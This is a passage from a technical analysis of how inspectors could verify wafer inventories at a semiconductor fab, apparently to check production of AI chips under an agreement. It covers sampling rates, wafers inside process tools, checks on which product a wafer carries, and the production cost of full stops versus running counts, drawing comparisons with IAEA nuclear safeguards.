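Spreading misdeclared wafers across more carriers makes them easier to find, provided that inspectors check all 25 slots of every carrier they open. If 1,000 misdeclared wafers were in 1,000 different carriers, one carrier in six would contain one, and 14 openings would be enough. A small shortage in each of many uranium drums may be hidden by measurement error, but one wafer in a slot that should be empty is as easy to see as 25. A sensible operator would therefore fill whole carriers with misdeclared wafers, so the first row of the table is the case to plan for.

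Extra wafers also need free slots, which a full carrier doesn't have. If the fab's 150,000 wafers were in 10,000 carriers with 15 wafers each, every carrier would have room for ten more. An operator would need 100 carriers to hide 1,000 extra wafers, and inspectors would have to open 228 carriers.

Carriers listed as empty can each hold 25 wafers, so they should form their own stratum. Inspectors can check them by weight, without opening the door. A full carrier weighs about 9.5 kilograms, according to Wang and colleagues, and its 25 wafers account for roughly 3.2 kilograms of that. A good scale could reveal a single wafer, which weighs about 128 grams, if inspectors knew the weight of the empty carrier.

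The operator gains nothing by splitting the misdeclared wafers between strata. For given values of *x* and *g*, the formula sets the same sampling fraction for every stratum (5.6 percent for a detection quantity of 1,000), so a bad carrier is equally likely to be sampled whichever stratum it is in.

Repeated counts also raise the chance of detection. An operator who kept 1,000 misdeclared wafers in the fab all year would face six counts, one every two months. If inspectors opened only 104 carriers each time, they would have a 50 percent chance of detecting the wafers at each count but a 98 percent chance over the year. Inspectors need the larger sample for a violation that lasts only a few months.

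None of these figures covers carriers that are missing from the list, because inspectors can find those only by searching the floor.

### What counts as a defect

Joy's guide treats an item as a defect only if the new measurement differs from the recorded one by more than a set limit, usually three standard deviations of the measurement. Inspectors can count wafers exactly, so in principle they could treat any difference as a defect.

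Fabs make mistakes. Wang and colleagues complained that when staff moved wafers by hand, slot positions and wafer totals disagreed with the database no matter how careful the staff were. Automation has probably made such errors much rarer, but engineers still split lots and replace broken wafers. The agreement should distinguish discrepancies that could hide production from those that could not.

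| Finding in an opened carrier | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| A wafer in a slot listed as empty | Defect |
| A listed wafer is absent | Defect, unless the operator can produce the wafer or its remains |
| An identifier that is not on the carrier's line | Defect, unless the log shows an exchange before the cutoff |
| An identifier that inspectors have already read on another wafer | Defect |
| The right wafers in the wrong slots | Clerical error, which the operator corrects |
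| An identifier that the machine cannot read | Unresolved until someone reads the ordinary characters or identifies the wafer another way |

Under Joy's guide, if the first sample contains even one defect, the plant remeasures a second random sample of the same size from every stratum. If the first sample covered half of a stratum or more, the second round covers the rest of it. If the second round also finds a defect, the plant must remeasure every unsealed item it has not yet checked.

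In the reference fab, the two samples would total 672 carriers. A full check would add 5,328 carriers, which would take 444 more hours of sorter time.

This rule would be too strict for an honest fab with a few bad records. Suppose six of the 6,000 carriers have an innocent error that the operator can't explain. The first sample of 336 would include at least one of them 29 percent of the time, and inspectors would open every carrier in 7.5 percent of counts. With 60 such errors, they would open every carrier in 94 percent of counts. The IAEA usually keeps the chance of a false alarm very low, for example at 1 percent.

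One remedy is to let the operator explain a mismatch with evidence from before the draw, such as an entry in a log whose hash the inspectors already hold. Another is to tolerate one unexplained mismatch and open more carriers. To have a 90 percent chance of finding at least two of 40 bad carriers, inspectors would need to open about 560, instead of the 336 needed to find at least one. The tolerated mismatch should involve only a single wafer, though. A typing error would not explain a whole carrier of 25 unlisted wafers, so finding one should lead directly to a full check.

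### Which chip is on the wafer

An operator who records AI wafers as phone-chip wafers would pass every check described so far. The slot map shows that a wafer is present, and the engraved code shows which blank it supposedly started as, but the same blank could have become either product. To find out which chip the fab is making, inspectors have to look at the pattern on the front of the wafer or wait for the finished chip.

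| Method | What it can establish | When it works | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the die | Whether the die is as large as a leading AI chip | After the first patterned layer | The die size of unreleased products |
| Comparing patterns | Whether the wafer matches a reference for the declared product | At any layer with a reference image | The floor plan of the chip and, at high magnification, its circuits and the fab's process |
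| Following the wafer to completion | What the finished chip can do | 45 days after the count, on average | The performance of unreleased products and possibly the fab's yield |

Die size is the easiest property to check. The pattern repeats across the wafer, and a low-resolution photograph with a scale is enough to measure the distance between repeats. By the approximation used earlier, a wafer fits about 63 dies of the H100's size, but about 640 dies of 100 square millimeters, a typical size for a phone processor. A person could see the difference at a glance. This check can quickly clear wafers with small dies, but a large die doesn't prove a violation, because some server processors, network switches and gaming graphics chips are also very large. An operator with time to prepare could evade the check by dividing an AI chip into several smaller dies and joining them in the package.

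The operator may object least to this method, since anyone can measure the die of a chip that is already on sale. Inspectors could also take the die size from the fab's own wafer maps. PDF Solutions' *SEMI E142* describes a standard format for these maps, which can hold detailed information about each die. But a map with test results would show how many dies work, and yield is one of a chipmaker's most closely guarded numbers. Inspectors would need a copy without the results and would have to check it against a real wafer.

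Comparing patterns is more specific, because two products with dies of the same size still have different layouts. Even a modest image shows where a chip has large blocks of memory and where it repeats the same computing unit. But this method needs many reference images, since each new layer changes what the camera sees. The products that Kopp and colleagues simulated have up to 44 patterned layers, so a fab with ten products could need 440 references.

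The images would also contain secrets belonging to both the fab and its customers. Research on verifying nuclear warheads suggests protecting these with an information barrier. A sealed device would photograph the wafer, compare the image with a stored reference and show only a green or red light. The operator would have to trust that the device did not keep the image, and the inspectors that nobody had tampered with it. They would also need to know that the reference for the "phone chip" came from a real phone chip.

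Following a wafer to completion avoids that problem. Inspectors record the identifiers of a few wafers during the count, photograph the marks and return when the wafers are finished. They then choose a die at random, have it packaged and test what it can do. If wafers are spread evenly along the 90-day process, half will finish within 45 days. If inspectors also photographed the wafer along the way and its chip passes the test, they can use those photographs as reference images for later counts.

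The main weakness is the delay, because the operator could have shipped most of the other counted wafers by the time a test revealed a false product name. The operator could also scrap a wafer before it was finished, so inspectors should have the right to collect the remains of any wafers they are following and to ask why if many of them fail.

For all three methods, one wafer from each carrier is usually enough, because a lot normally contains a single product. A carrier with several lots would need one wafer from each. If the operator mixed AI wafers into lots of another product, testing one wafer per carrier would often miss them. Baker's formula for sampling finished chips applies here if each draw is treated as a random choice from all 150,000 wafers:

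number of wafers to test = log(0.10) / log(1 − M/150,000)

For *M* = 1,000 mislabeled wafers, this gives 345, close to the 336 carriers for the ordinary check. Inspectors could therefore measure the die on one wafer from each opened carrier with little extra work, and follow only a few wafers to completion.

Even a check that never looks at a pattern reveals commercial information, because the operator must open one line of the committed list for each sampled carrier. That line normally includes a product code and a process step. A sample of 336 carriers would show a customer's share of the fab's production to within about four percentage points, which competitors and investors would pay to know. The operator could replace the product code with a class, such as "AI chip" or "other," and show the full code only if the measured die didn't fit the class.

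### Wafers that will never become chips

A fab also contains many wafers that it will never sell. Monitor wafers go through a machine so that engineers can measure the film or the etch on them. Dummy wafers fill unused positions in machines that work properly only with a full load. Engineers use test wafers to try a new recipe. Staff often strip and polish these wafers for reuse, which can damage or remove the engraved mark.

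Monitor wafers complicate the comparison between a carrier's contents and the list because they travel in the same kind of carrier as product wafers, and sometimes alongside them. If the list covers only work in progress, an inspector who finds three monitor wafers in a carrier will record three false discrepancies. If inspectors ignore monitor wafers, an operator can hide AI wafers by calling them monitors.

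The operator should therefore list every wafer in the building and mark the non-product wafers, which would form another stratum. If the reference fab had 20,000 non-product wafers in 800 carriers, inspectors would need to open 45 of those carriers to detect 1,000 product wafers among them.

The check is simple, because most monitor and dummy wafers are bare or have a plain film. An inspector can tell them from wafers with hundreds of identical dies without learning any secrets. Test wafers are harder to check, since some have real circuit patterns on a few layers. The agreement could limit their number and require the operator to scrap them under observation. Trial lots of a new product should count as ordinary work in progress, since the fab could finish and sell them.

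Some dummy wafers stay inside a furnace from one run to the next, so inspectors won't find them in any carrier.

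## Accounting for wafers inside process tools

While a tool is working on a lot, some or all of the lot's wafers are outside their carrier, so an inspector at a load port may find 21 wafers, or none, in a carrier listed as holding 25. Under the assumptions below, the reference fab would have about 22,000 wafers outside carriers at any moment, more than half of them in furnaces. Almost all would come out of the tools within about 12 hours, so inspectors can usually wait for them instead of opening a machine.

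### Where wafers sit in each kind of tool

Many etching and deposition machines are cluster tools, with several sealed chambers around a central robot. *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry* (Romauch and Hartl, 2016) describes the usual design. Wafers enter through an airlock called a load lock, and the robot moves them between chambers under vacuum to protect them from oxidation and contamination. A tool usually has two load locks, each serving one lot at a time, so it can work on at most two lots at once. In one of the paper's examples, a tool with three chambers processes two wafers from one lot and one from another while the remaining wafers wait. If a tool with four chambers were processing a single full lot of 25 wafers, about 21 would be in the carrier.

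Lithography scanners are usually connected to a track, a line of modules that coat, bake and develop the wafers. In the scheduling model of Chalil Madathil and colleagues, a lot that enters the combined tool stays there until all the tool's steps are done. The wafers pass through in single file, so part of the lot is in the carrier and part is spread along the track. Fabs often run several lots that need the same photomask one after another, according to *An Aligned Constraint Programming Model For Serial Batch Scheduling* (2025), and ion implanters also process lots in series. Lots waiting their turn stay in their carriers.

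In a wet bench, a robot lowers racks of perhaps 25 to 50 wafers into a row of chemical baths, so whole lots are outside their carriers at once.

Batch furnaces hold the most wafers for the longest time. *Parallel Batch Scheduling With Incompatible Job Families Via Constraint Programming* (2024) explains that fabs load many lots together because processing takes so long. The wafers stand in a tall rack called a boat. ASM's *SONORA*, a product page for a current 300-millimeter furnace, gives a batch size of up to 150 wafers and lists two reactors with a dual-boat arrangement. ASM's *A400 DUO*, which describes a furnace for smaller wafers, explains that the extra boat ensures a second load is always ready when the first run ends. A furnace can therefore hold twice as many wafers outside their carriers as it is heating at that moment.

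Some furnaces also store closed carriers. The largest 300-millimeter model in JTEKT's *Vertical furnace* processes up to 100 wafers at a time and has room for 16 FOUPs. Five such furnaces could store all 80 unlisted carriers from the earlier examples. The floor plan inspectors use for their search must therefore include every storage position inside a tool.

Opening a running tool to look inside would usually ruin the wafers. Air would get into the vacuum chambers, and a furnace in use is full of hot gas that may be toxic or flammable. A wafer left too long in an acid bath loses too much material. Interrupting a lithography step does less harm, because staff can often strip the coating and start again.

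The tool also needs time to recover. Technicians have to restore the vacuum or temperature, run test wafers and measure the results before they release it for production. *Advanced Process Control for Semiconductor Thermal Process* (Matsuda, Miyata and colleagues, 2002) reports that the measurements took at least a few hours for a furnace. Instruments built into the tools have probably shortened that time since then.

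### How many wafers are in the tools

A lot spends much of its 90 days waiting. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the complications that fabs must schedule around, including transport delays, equipment failures and the need to collect lots into batches. The ratio of total cycle time to processing time is called the X-factor. A common rule of thumb puts it between two and four, but chipmakers seldom publish their own figures, so the value of three used here is an assumption.

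| Cycle time divided by processing time | Lots at a process step | Average time at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 | 65 minutes |
| 3 | 2,000 | 43 minutes |
| 4 | 1,500 | 32 minutes |
| 5 | 1,200 | 26 minutes |

The number of tools gives a rough check on the figure of 2,000 lots at a process step. If the reference fab had 1,314 tools, like the SMT2020 model, that would be about 1.5 lots per tool, or about 1.2 without the furnaces, which take six lots at a time. This is possible, since a cluster tool can work on two lots at once. But it leaves little time for breakdowns and maintenance, so either the fab has more tools than the model or 2,000 is too high.

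These 2,000 lots contain 50,000 wafers, but most are still in carriers at the load ports. The next table estimates how many are outside carriers. The step counts and times are illustrative, chosen to add up to 30 days of processing. Little's law then gives the number outside carriers from these figures and the flow of 69 wafers an hour through each step.

| Tool type | Steps per lot | Time for a full lot | Lots at a step | Time each wafer is outside its carrier | Wafers outside carriers |
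|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch furnace | 30 | 6 hours | 500 | 6 hours | 12,500 |
| Wet bench | 40 | 1 hour | 110 | 1 hour | 2,800 |
| Scanner and track | 50 | 1 hour | 140 | 30 minutes | 1,700 |
| Single-wafer tools, including measurement | 880 | 31 minutes | 1,250 | 5 minutes | 5,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 2,000 | | 22,100 |

Furnaces perform 3 percent of the steps in this example but account for 57 percent of the wafers outside carriers. If single-wafer tools did half of the furnace steps instead, the total would fall to about 16,000. Loaded boats waiting would add to the total in either case.

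Inspectors at an enrichment plant can ignore the gas in the cascade because it is a small part of the stock, but a fab's tools hold too many wafers to ignore. The reference fab's tools hold about 22,000 wafers, which is 15 percent of its stock and nearly nine times the high end of the range from Baker's estimate.

### What the tool records about each wafer

SEMI's E90 standard, first published in 1999, requires a tool to manage information about each wafer it contains. It defines wafers (which SEMI calls "substrates"), batches, and the places where each can be. In June 2026, SEMI approved a proposal to revise E90. The proposal, *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)*, describes the standard as widely adopted in 300-millimeter fabs.

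E90 classes a wafer as needing processing, in process, or finished processing. According to the proposal, a wafer stays "in process" while it moves through several chambers, so after a breakdown the factory's software may not show which chambers it has been through. The committee wants to add optional states for the individual chambers and aims to finish in June 2027. This gap matters more to process engineers than to inspectors counting wafers, who only need to know whether the wafer is in the tool.

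A gap in batch tracking is more serious. An earlier proposal, SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2025), explains that when a tool assembles a batch, it sends no message with each wafer's new location. Under one of the standard's rules, the place for the batch becomes "occupied" only after every wafer has arrived, so a boat holding 149 of its 150 wafers could still appear unoccupied. The same problem occurs during unloading. SEMI revised E90 in November 2025, but many furnaces already in use will probably follow older versions for years.

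Inspectors can avoid this problem by treating a tool and the carriers assigned to it as one item, as with a sorter that is splitting a wafer lot. The operator's list should then name the carrier each wafer came from, and mark that carrier as empty if its wafers are in the tool.

Inspectors should also look closely at one of E90's final states, "LOST". It applies when a wafer has broken or when someone or something outside the tool has removed it. A wafer that a technician carried away could therefore have the same status as one that shattered. Inspectors could ask for a list of every wafer marked as lost since the previous count and match each one with the pieces in the scrap bin.

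The production database provides little independent confirmation of these records. In Critical Manufacturing's *Sub Material Tracking E90*, the MES records the start and end of a wafer's processing when the tool reports them. If the two records agree, the MES has copied the tool's messages correctly, but those messages could still be false. Even unfalsified records may be incomplete, since the IEEE roadmap still lists better tracing of individual wafers as a difficult challenge for the industry.

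### Four ways to deal with a tool

Inspectors could accept the tool's log, watch its load ports until the wafers come out, stop new lots from entering until it is empty, or wait for its next scheduled maintenance.

| Treatment | Waiting time after the cutoff | Evidence obtained | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the tool log | None | The operator's record of the wafers that entered and left | Any wafer missing from the log |
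| Watch the load ports | Up to about half an hour for a lot in a single-wafer tool, 6 to 12 hours for a furnace | The wafers themselves, with their identifiers | Wafers that stay inside or leave through a service panel |
| Hold new loading | About the same | The wafers, and a moment when the tool should be empty | Wafers that stay inside |
| Check at maintenance | Days to months | A direct look at the interior | Wafers present at the cutoff left long ago |

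Accepting the log takes no extra work and may be enough for most tools if inspectors check a sample of the lots afterward. Of the 336 carriers in the sample for detecting 1,000 misdeclared wafers, about 112 would be at a process step when inspectors selected them, including about 28 in furnaces. Inspectors could wait for those lots to finish the step and then send them to the sorter.

A sample of listed lots would not reveal unlisted wafers in a tool, so inspectors also need to watch some, but not all, of the 2,600 load ports. Cameras could cover every furnace, and inspectors could watch a random sample of the other tools. Single-wafer tools are poor hiding places because each holds so few wafers. To hide 1,000 unlisted wafers in them at the cutoff, at five per tool, an operator would need 200 of the fab's roughly 1,200 single-wafer tools. A random sample of 13 single-wafer tools would have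 a 90 percent chance of including at least one of those 200.

A camera at a load port shows carriers arriving and leaving but usually not the wafers, which move behind a closed door. Inspectors would count the wafers with a sorter or the slot scan at the next tool. They could also weigh the carrier before and after the process step.

Pausing the loading of new wafers gives stronger evidence, because any product wafer that comes out after the tool should be empty was undeclared. The method works best where runs are short. At a furnace, the wafers on a waiting boat have often just been cleaned and must be heated within a time limit, so the operator would normally have to process that load too. The tool then stands idle until new wafers arrive, and the fab loses production.

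Inspectors can look inside a tool during maintenance without causing an extra stop. *Hybrid ASP-based multi-objective scheduling of semiconductor manufacturing processes (Extended version)* (2023) models a fab in which each group of tools needs maintenance after a number of lots, or an amount of processing time, between a set minimum and maximum. Inspectors could use these limits to predict roughly when a tool will be open. An average tool in the reference fab handles 51 lot-steps a day, so if it needed maintenance every 1,000 lots, inspectors would wait at most about 20 days.

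By the next maintenance visit, the tool would contain none of the product wafers it held at the cutoff. By contrast, when the IAEA leaves a sealed reactor core unchecked until its next opening, the same fuel is still inside. Maintenance visits therefore can't replace counting wafers as they come out, but they are useful for checking what stays in the tool permanently.

### One furnace from the cutoff to the last wafer

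Consider an imaginary furnace with one reactor, two boats and 16 storage positions for carriers. The processing time, including heating and cooling, is six hours. At noon, the cutoff, the furnace contains 325 product wafers:

- 150 wafers from six lots are on the first boat, which entered the reactor at 10:00.
- 100 wafers from four lots are on the second boat, which is waiting.
- 75 wafers are in three closed carriers in the furnace's storage area.

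The ten empty carriers whose lots are on the boats are also in storage. Three more carriers, for dummy and monitor wafers, fill the remaining positions. The operator has committed to a list of all these wafers and carriers, and inspectors are watching the load port.

| Time | Event | Listed product wafers counted | Not yet counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Cutoff | 0 | 325 |
| 12:20 | The furnace has brought the three full carriers to its load port, where a sensor scanned their slots | 75 | 250 |
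| 16:00 | The first run ends and the robot starts to unload the boat | 75 | 250 |
| 16:15 | The second boat enters the reactor | 75 | 250 |
| 17:00 | The last of the six carriers from the first run leaves | 225 | 100 |
| 22:15 | The second run ends | 225 | 100 |
| 23:00 | The last of the four carriers from the second run leaves | 325 | 0 |

The inspectors see the last wafer 11 hours after the cutoff. Other carriers may enter the furnace in the meantime, but the movement log shows that they were elsewhere at noon. A listed wafer that does not come out counts as missing until the operator produces it or its pieces.

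The wait could be longer in some furnaces. The ASM furnace for smaller wafers can move wafers from its first reactor to its second for another process without exposing them to oxygen. A load that went through two six-hour runs this way would be out of sight for at least 12 hours.

### Dummy wafers that stay inside

The boats hold other wafers besides the 250 product wafers. Each boat in the example has 170 slots. The second boat holds 100 product wafers, 50 fill dummies that take the place of missing lots, 5 monitor wafers, and 15 dummies that stay on the boat between runs. The proportions resemble those of a used furnace for 6-inch wafers listed on openbare-verkopen.be (2024), a Belgian sales site. That furnace has a 170-slot boat for 150 product wafers, and it can store 12 carriers of product wafers and 9 carriers of monitors and dummies.

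Fabs use fill dummies because the number of wafers on a boat affects the film that forms on each one. An operator could load 50 unlisted product wafers in place of the dummies, and the load would look normal from outside. But those wafers would have to come out after the run, and they would need two carriers. Inspectors should scan the carriers that receive the dummies and check that the wafers in them have no circuit patterns.

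Some furnaces can run without fill dummies. Matsuda and colleagues described software that adjusts the temperature and processing time to the number of wafers. They tested it with 100 wafers in a 200-millimeter furnace built for 150. As the software learned from each run, the variation in film thickness between wafers fell from 3.74 percent in the first run to 2.27 percent in the third, within their 3 percent target. On such a furnace, the settings are evidence of how many wafers the operator loaded, so an operator who declared 100 wafers would have to explain settings for 150.

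The resident dummies are harder to check because they don't come out after a run. The reference fab would need at least 83 reactors to process 500 lots in batches of six. With two boats for each reactor and 15 resident dummies on each boat, its furnaces would contain about 2,500 resident dummies. An operator would gain little by hiding product wafers in their place, because every run would deposit or grow another unwanted film on the wafers, or heat them again, and a few runs would probably ruin them. The operator could declare a fixed number of resident dummies for each boat, and inspectors could confirm it when staff next take the boat out for cleaning.

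Inspectors can check the carriers in a furnace's storage area much sooner. The area is separate from the reactor, so the furnace could bring all 16 carriers to the load port one at a time while a run continues. At three minutes each, this would take less than an hour. Inspectors should then look into the emptied positions through a window or with a camera, because the operator's software controls the robot, as it does in a stocker, and could skip a carrier.

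### Where the comparison with a reactor core holds

Inspectors could treat a process tool much like the core of a reactor that refuels while running, and infer its contents from what enters and leaves:

wafers inside = wafers inside at the last check + wafers that entered since − wafers that left since

The calculation needs a verified starting point. The IAEA (1985) takes an initial inventory of the reactor core, and fab inspectors could take theirs when the tool is open for maintenance or has run empty. After that, they would need a reliable count of the wafers entering and leaving through the load ports. The automatic bundle counters at the reactors also test whether each bundle has the properties of used fuel. An identifier reader at a fab would give more information, because it would show which wafer had come out.

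Wafers are also easier to verify because they leave the tool within hours, whereas a fuel bundle typically stays in the core for months. An inspector can therefore confirm the result for every wafer listed as in a tool during a single visit.

The comparison is weaker for other exit routes. Even at the reactors, the IAEA worried that the small fuel bundles could leave by many undeclared routes, and it used cameras, seals and radiation monitors to cover them. A wafer is much lighter than a fuel bundle and gives off no radiation. Technicians regularly open the service panels of process tools for repairs, and a fab has more than a thousand tools. Inspectors could seal the furnace panels during the count, but sealing every tool all year would be impractical.

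Gaps in surveillance would be much easier to repair at a fab than at a reactor. The 1985 guide estimated that inspectors might need up to 30 man-days to re-establish the inventory of a large reactor of this type after losing track of its fuel, compared with 4 for the yearly verification. If a camera at a process tool failed, inspectors could stop new loading and wait for the tool to empty, which would take about half an hour for a typical single-wafer tool and up to 12 hours for a furnace.

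## What the count would cost in production

The reference fab would lose about 1,700 wafers if it stopped for a complete count, more than the 1,000 misdeclared wafers the inspectors would be looking for. If it kept running during the count, it would lose only a few wafers, and the count would take about 40 inspector-days. These estimates are rough, because nobody appears to have published figures for such an inspection.

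### Three ways to run the inspection

The three designs compared here all involve opening the same sample of 336 carriers. In each, inspectors arrive unannounced, take the latest list the operator has deposited, and watch the exits until they finish. The estimates also assume the following.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reading one tag or photographing one storage position | 30 seconds | Guess |
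| Opening one carrier, with docking and purging | 8 minutes | Published sorter speeds |
| Number of bays | 24 | The fab that Wright and colleagues simulated |
| Inspectors on each eight-hour shift | 20 for a stop or a freeze, 10 for a running count | Guess |
| Extra output lost in winding down and restarting after a full stop | 8 hours' worth | Guess |
| Price of a finished wafer | $20,000 | Rough price for a leading-edge process |

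For a full stop, inspectors would give the operator a day to wind down, so that lots with a time limit could reach a safe point. The MES would then start no new process steps, and the last furnaces would empty within about 12 hours. Meanwhile, inspectors would read the tags at all 10,000 positions, which is 83 hours of work for one person. Vehicles would move only the sampled carriers, and four sorters would need about 11 hours to check them. Including time to reconcile the results, the fab would be stopped for about 16 hours. The wind-down and restart would lose another eight hours' worth of output, making the total loss one day's production, or 1,667 wafers.

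More inspectors would allow a shorter stop. If the vehicles stopped for only an hour, many tools would keep working on lots already at their load ports, but reading every tag in that time would take more than 80 inspectors.

An area-by-area freeze would stop each bay in turn for about an hour while inspectors read its roughly 420 positions. Furnaces would keep running. Counting the whole fab would take 24 hours. Some tools would also run out of work while other bays were stopped, so the fab might lose one to three hours of output in total, or 70 to 210 wafers.

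This design needs the most inspectors, because they have to check every carrier that crosses from an uncounted bay to a counted one. If destinations are random, that is on average one move in six, or 14,400 carriers in 24 hours at one move a second.

In a running count, nothing stops. Inspectors draw the 336 carriers about ten at a time, and vehicles take each one to a sorter and back:

336 retrievals + 336 returns = 672 moves

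672 ÷ 86,400 moves a day = 0.8 percent of a day's traffic

If every carrier stopped in storage on both trips, the share would double to 1.6 percent. Simulations by Gu and colleagues suggest that the extra traffic would hardly matter unless the transport system was already close to its limit. With 200 vehicles, the average task took about 117 seconds at 1.0 new tasks a second, about 136 seconds at 1.5, and about 204 seconds at 2.0.

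The inspection would affect the sorters more. Opening 336 carriers takes 45 hours of sorter time, so two machines would be busy for most of a day. A fab with ten sorters could probably spare two, but a fab with three might have to postpone its own work.

The count would occupy each sampled lot for about half an hour: six minutes of travel, about 16 in the queue and eight at the sorter. Most lots would finish no later than they otherwise would, since they spend much of their time waiting anyway. The exceptions are lots needed to complete a furnace batch, because one late lot can hold up five others. The operator could fill the gap with another lot or with dummy wafers. If the sorter damaged one wafer in 10,000, it would damage about one of the 8,400 wafers in the sample.

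| | Full stop | Area-by-area freeze | Running count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from arrival to result | 40 hours | 32 hours | 32 hours |
| Inspector-days | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Output lost or delayed | 1,667 wafers | 70–210 wafers | A few wafers |
| Value at $20,000 a wafer | $33 million | $1.4–4.2 million | Under $0.1 million |
| Chance of finding 80 unlisted carriers in normal storage | Close to 100% | Close to 100% if the checks between bays work | 95%, with 150 supposedly vacant positions checked |
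| Chance of finding 1,000 misdeclared wafers in listed carriers | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Main weakness | The operator has a day to hide carriers off the floor plan | Carriers without tags can slip between bays | Depends on the movement log |

The full stop adds little. It raises the chance of finding unlisted carriers from 95 percent to nearly 100 percent, but inspectors could reach 98 percent in a count of the running fab by checking 50 more positions. It doesn't improve the check of what listed carriers contain, because the sample is the same. None of the designs would detect AI wafers listed under a false product name unless inspectors also looked at the pattern on the wafer.

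One stop at the first inspection could still be worthwhile, because the resulting count doesn't depend on the operator's log. Six stops a year would reduce the reference fab's output by 10,000 wafers, or 1.7 percent of its annual starts.

A running count can also become expensive if it turns up discrepancies. If two samples each contained an unexplained defect, the rule adapted from American fuel plants would require inspectors to open the other 5,328 carriers. Ten sorters, taking eight minutes per carrier, would need about three days. The 10,656 extra moves would add about 4 percent to daily traffic during that time. The full check would leave the sorters little time for other work, but it would probably still cost less than stopping the fab.

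### Why a stop costs more than its own length

The first reason is the time limits between process steps. Yeganeh and colleagues' scheduling software treats avoiding corrosion as a hard constraint, so it rules out any action that would violate that constraint, however much output the action would add.

If each lot in the reference fab goes through 30 time-limited stretches of four hours each, it spends 120 of its 2,160 hours (90 days) in the fab under a time limit. Thirty stretches is within the range that Kopp and colleagues counted. At any moment, about 330 lots with 8,300 wafers would be under a time limit, and a 16-hour stop without warning would put nearly all of them at risk. Staff could save some by cleaning the wafers and repeating a step. The day of winding down avoids most of this loss, but it also gives a dishonest operator a day to prepare.

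Tools also need checking after they have stood idle. If half of the fab's 1,314 tools each needed an hour of a technician's time, a crew of 50 would take 13 hours to release them for production. If a bad restart lost three days of output instead of eight hours, the total loss from a full stop would rise from 1,667 wafers to about 6,100.

Tools that restart late cause queues that outlast the delay. Suppose one group of tools comes back *R* hours after the rest of the fab and is normally busy for a fraction *u* of the time. Lots pile up during those *R* hours, and afterward the group can work them off only with its spare capacity. The time to clear the queue is:

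R × u/(1 − u)

A group that is normally busy 90 percent of the time and restarts 12 hours late needs another four and a half days to catch up. At 95 percent, it needs nine and a half days.

Whether the output is lost or only delayed depends on the busiest tools, which in many fabs are the lithography scanners. If they have spare capacity, the fab can catch up over the following weeks. If they normally run all the time, the fab can't make up the output it loses while they stand idle.

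### What real stoppages have cost

One of the best-documented stoppages was at Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, which stopped on February 16, 2021, after the authorities cut its power during a winter storm. Production was back to 90 percent on March 31, six weeks later, according to Kim (2021) in The Korea Times. A Samsung executive said that the stoppage had affected about 71,000 wafers and caused 300 to 400 billion won in damage, or up to $360 million. "Affected" may include wafers that were late or that the fab never started, so the number scrapped is unknown.

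The power cut accounted for only a small part of the six weeks. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung's US Austin Factory Restart to Take at Least One More Week* reported that Samsung was already preparing to restart on February 19. But inspections continued to delay production after power and water returned. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung's US Austin Factory Shutdown 'Prolonged'* put the plant's average sales at 10.7 billion won a day, so the damage equaled 28 to 37 days of sales.

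Samsung also had some warning of the outage but still lost weeks of production. Fortune (2021) reported that the company had taken measures to protect its equipment and the wafers in production. A Samsung executive quoted in ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million* believed that the fab had recovered sooner than expected.

A much shorter outage, a 30-minute power failure at a Samsung memory fab in 2018, destroyed 3 percent of the world's supply of NAND flash, according to SamMobile's *Samsung temporarily shuts down its chip plant in Texas* (2021). The figure is presumably a share of one month's supply, though the article doesn't give the period.

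Earthquakes have caused smaller losses relative to company size. After the Hualien earthquake in April 2024, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC evacuated some of its fabs, but more than 70 percent of its tools had recovered within ten hours. TSMC later estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion, or roughly $90 million. An earthquake in January 2025 cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion, and the company had to scrap some wafers in process.

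The costliest stoppage of 2026 was at Intel's Fab 28 in Kiryat Gat, Israel. On October 14 the neck of a gas cylinder exploded as workers unloaded the cylinder from a truck, killing two people. Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026) reported that the fab closed for two weeks and that Intel then had to work out which wafers in the line it could still use. The company expected an impact of about $300 million in the fourth quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown, to cost $600 million* put the lost revenue at about $600 million over two quarters.

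In June of the same year, a second fire in less than two weeks disrupted SK Hynix's memory-chip site in Cheongju, South Korea, and forced thousands of workers to leave (Tsai, 2026, *Second fire in less than two weeks disrupts SK Hynix's Cheongju chip campus*). But when the Taiwanese chipmaker Vanguard evacuated a fab after a roof fire in August, there was no major effect on its production lines (Chen, 2026, *Vanguard says Taoyuan fab fire did not disrupt production*). Apparently, an evacuation alone doesn't have to ruin the wafers.

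### Why a planned pause should cost less

Most of these accidents cut the power in the middle of process steps, damaged equipment or made the building unsafe, which a count would not do. In a planned pause, the tools finish their wafers, the power stays on, and the air stays clean and at the right temperature.

NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, also had to shut down two fabs in Austin in February 2021 when the utilities failed. According to the company, pipes burst in the cold, and crews had to cut through a roof to replace air-handling units. Staff first checked the safety systems and the air. They then powered up just under 1,000 tools in each fab, inspected the wafers in process, and measured the particles in every tool before using it for production. The company was still checking the safety of the buildings in mid-March.

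NXP's account also gives a rare figure for planned shutdowns. Safely idling a fab for scheduled maintenance normally takes the company about a week, and restarting it takes two more. If the reference fab produced nothing in those three weeks, it would lose 35,000 wafers, 21 times the estimate for a full stop. Six such shutdowns would take up more than a third of the year.

The NXP figure is probably too high for a count. A maintenance shutdown can involve switching off utilities and opening equipment, neither of which inspectors need, and some production presumably continues as the fab winds down. But the figure does show that eight hours may be too little for winding down and restarting. The TSMC earthquakes suggest that recovery can be faster, since most tools recovered within hours even though the stoppage was unplanned. A fab would probably lose between a day and a week of output from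 a 16-hour pause, and a trial at one willing fab would narrow that range considerably.

Inspectors could do a full count during a planned maintenance shutdown with little additional loss of production, much as the IAEA checks reactor cores during refueling. But the operator would know the date well in advance and could schedule any undeclared wafers to finish before it, so such a count would supplement short-notice inspections rather than replace them.

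### Inspectors in the cleanroom

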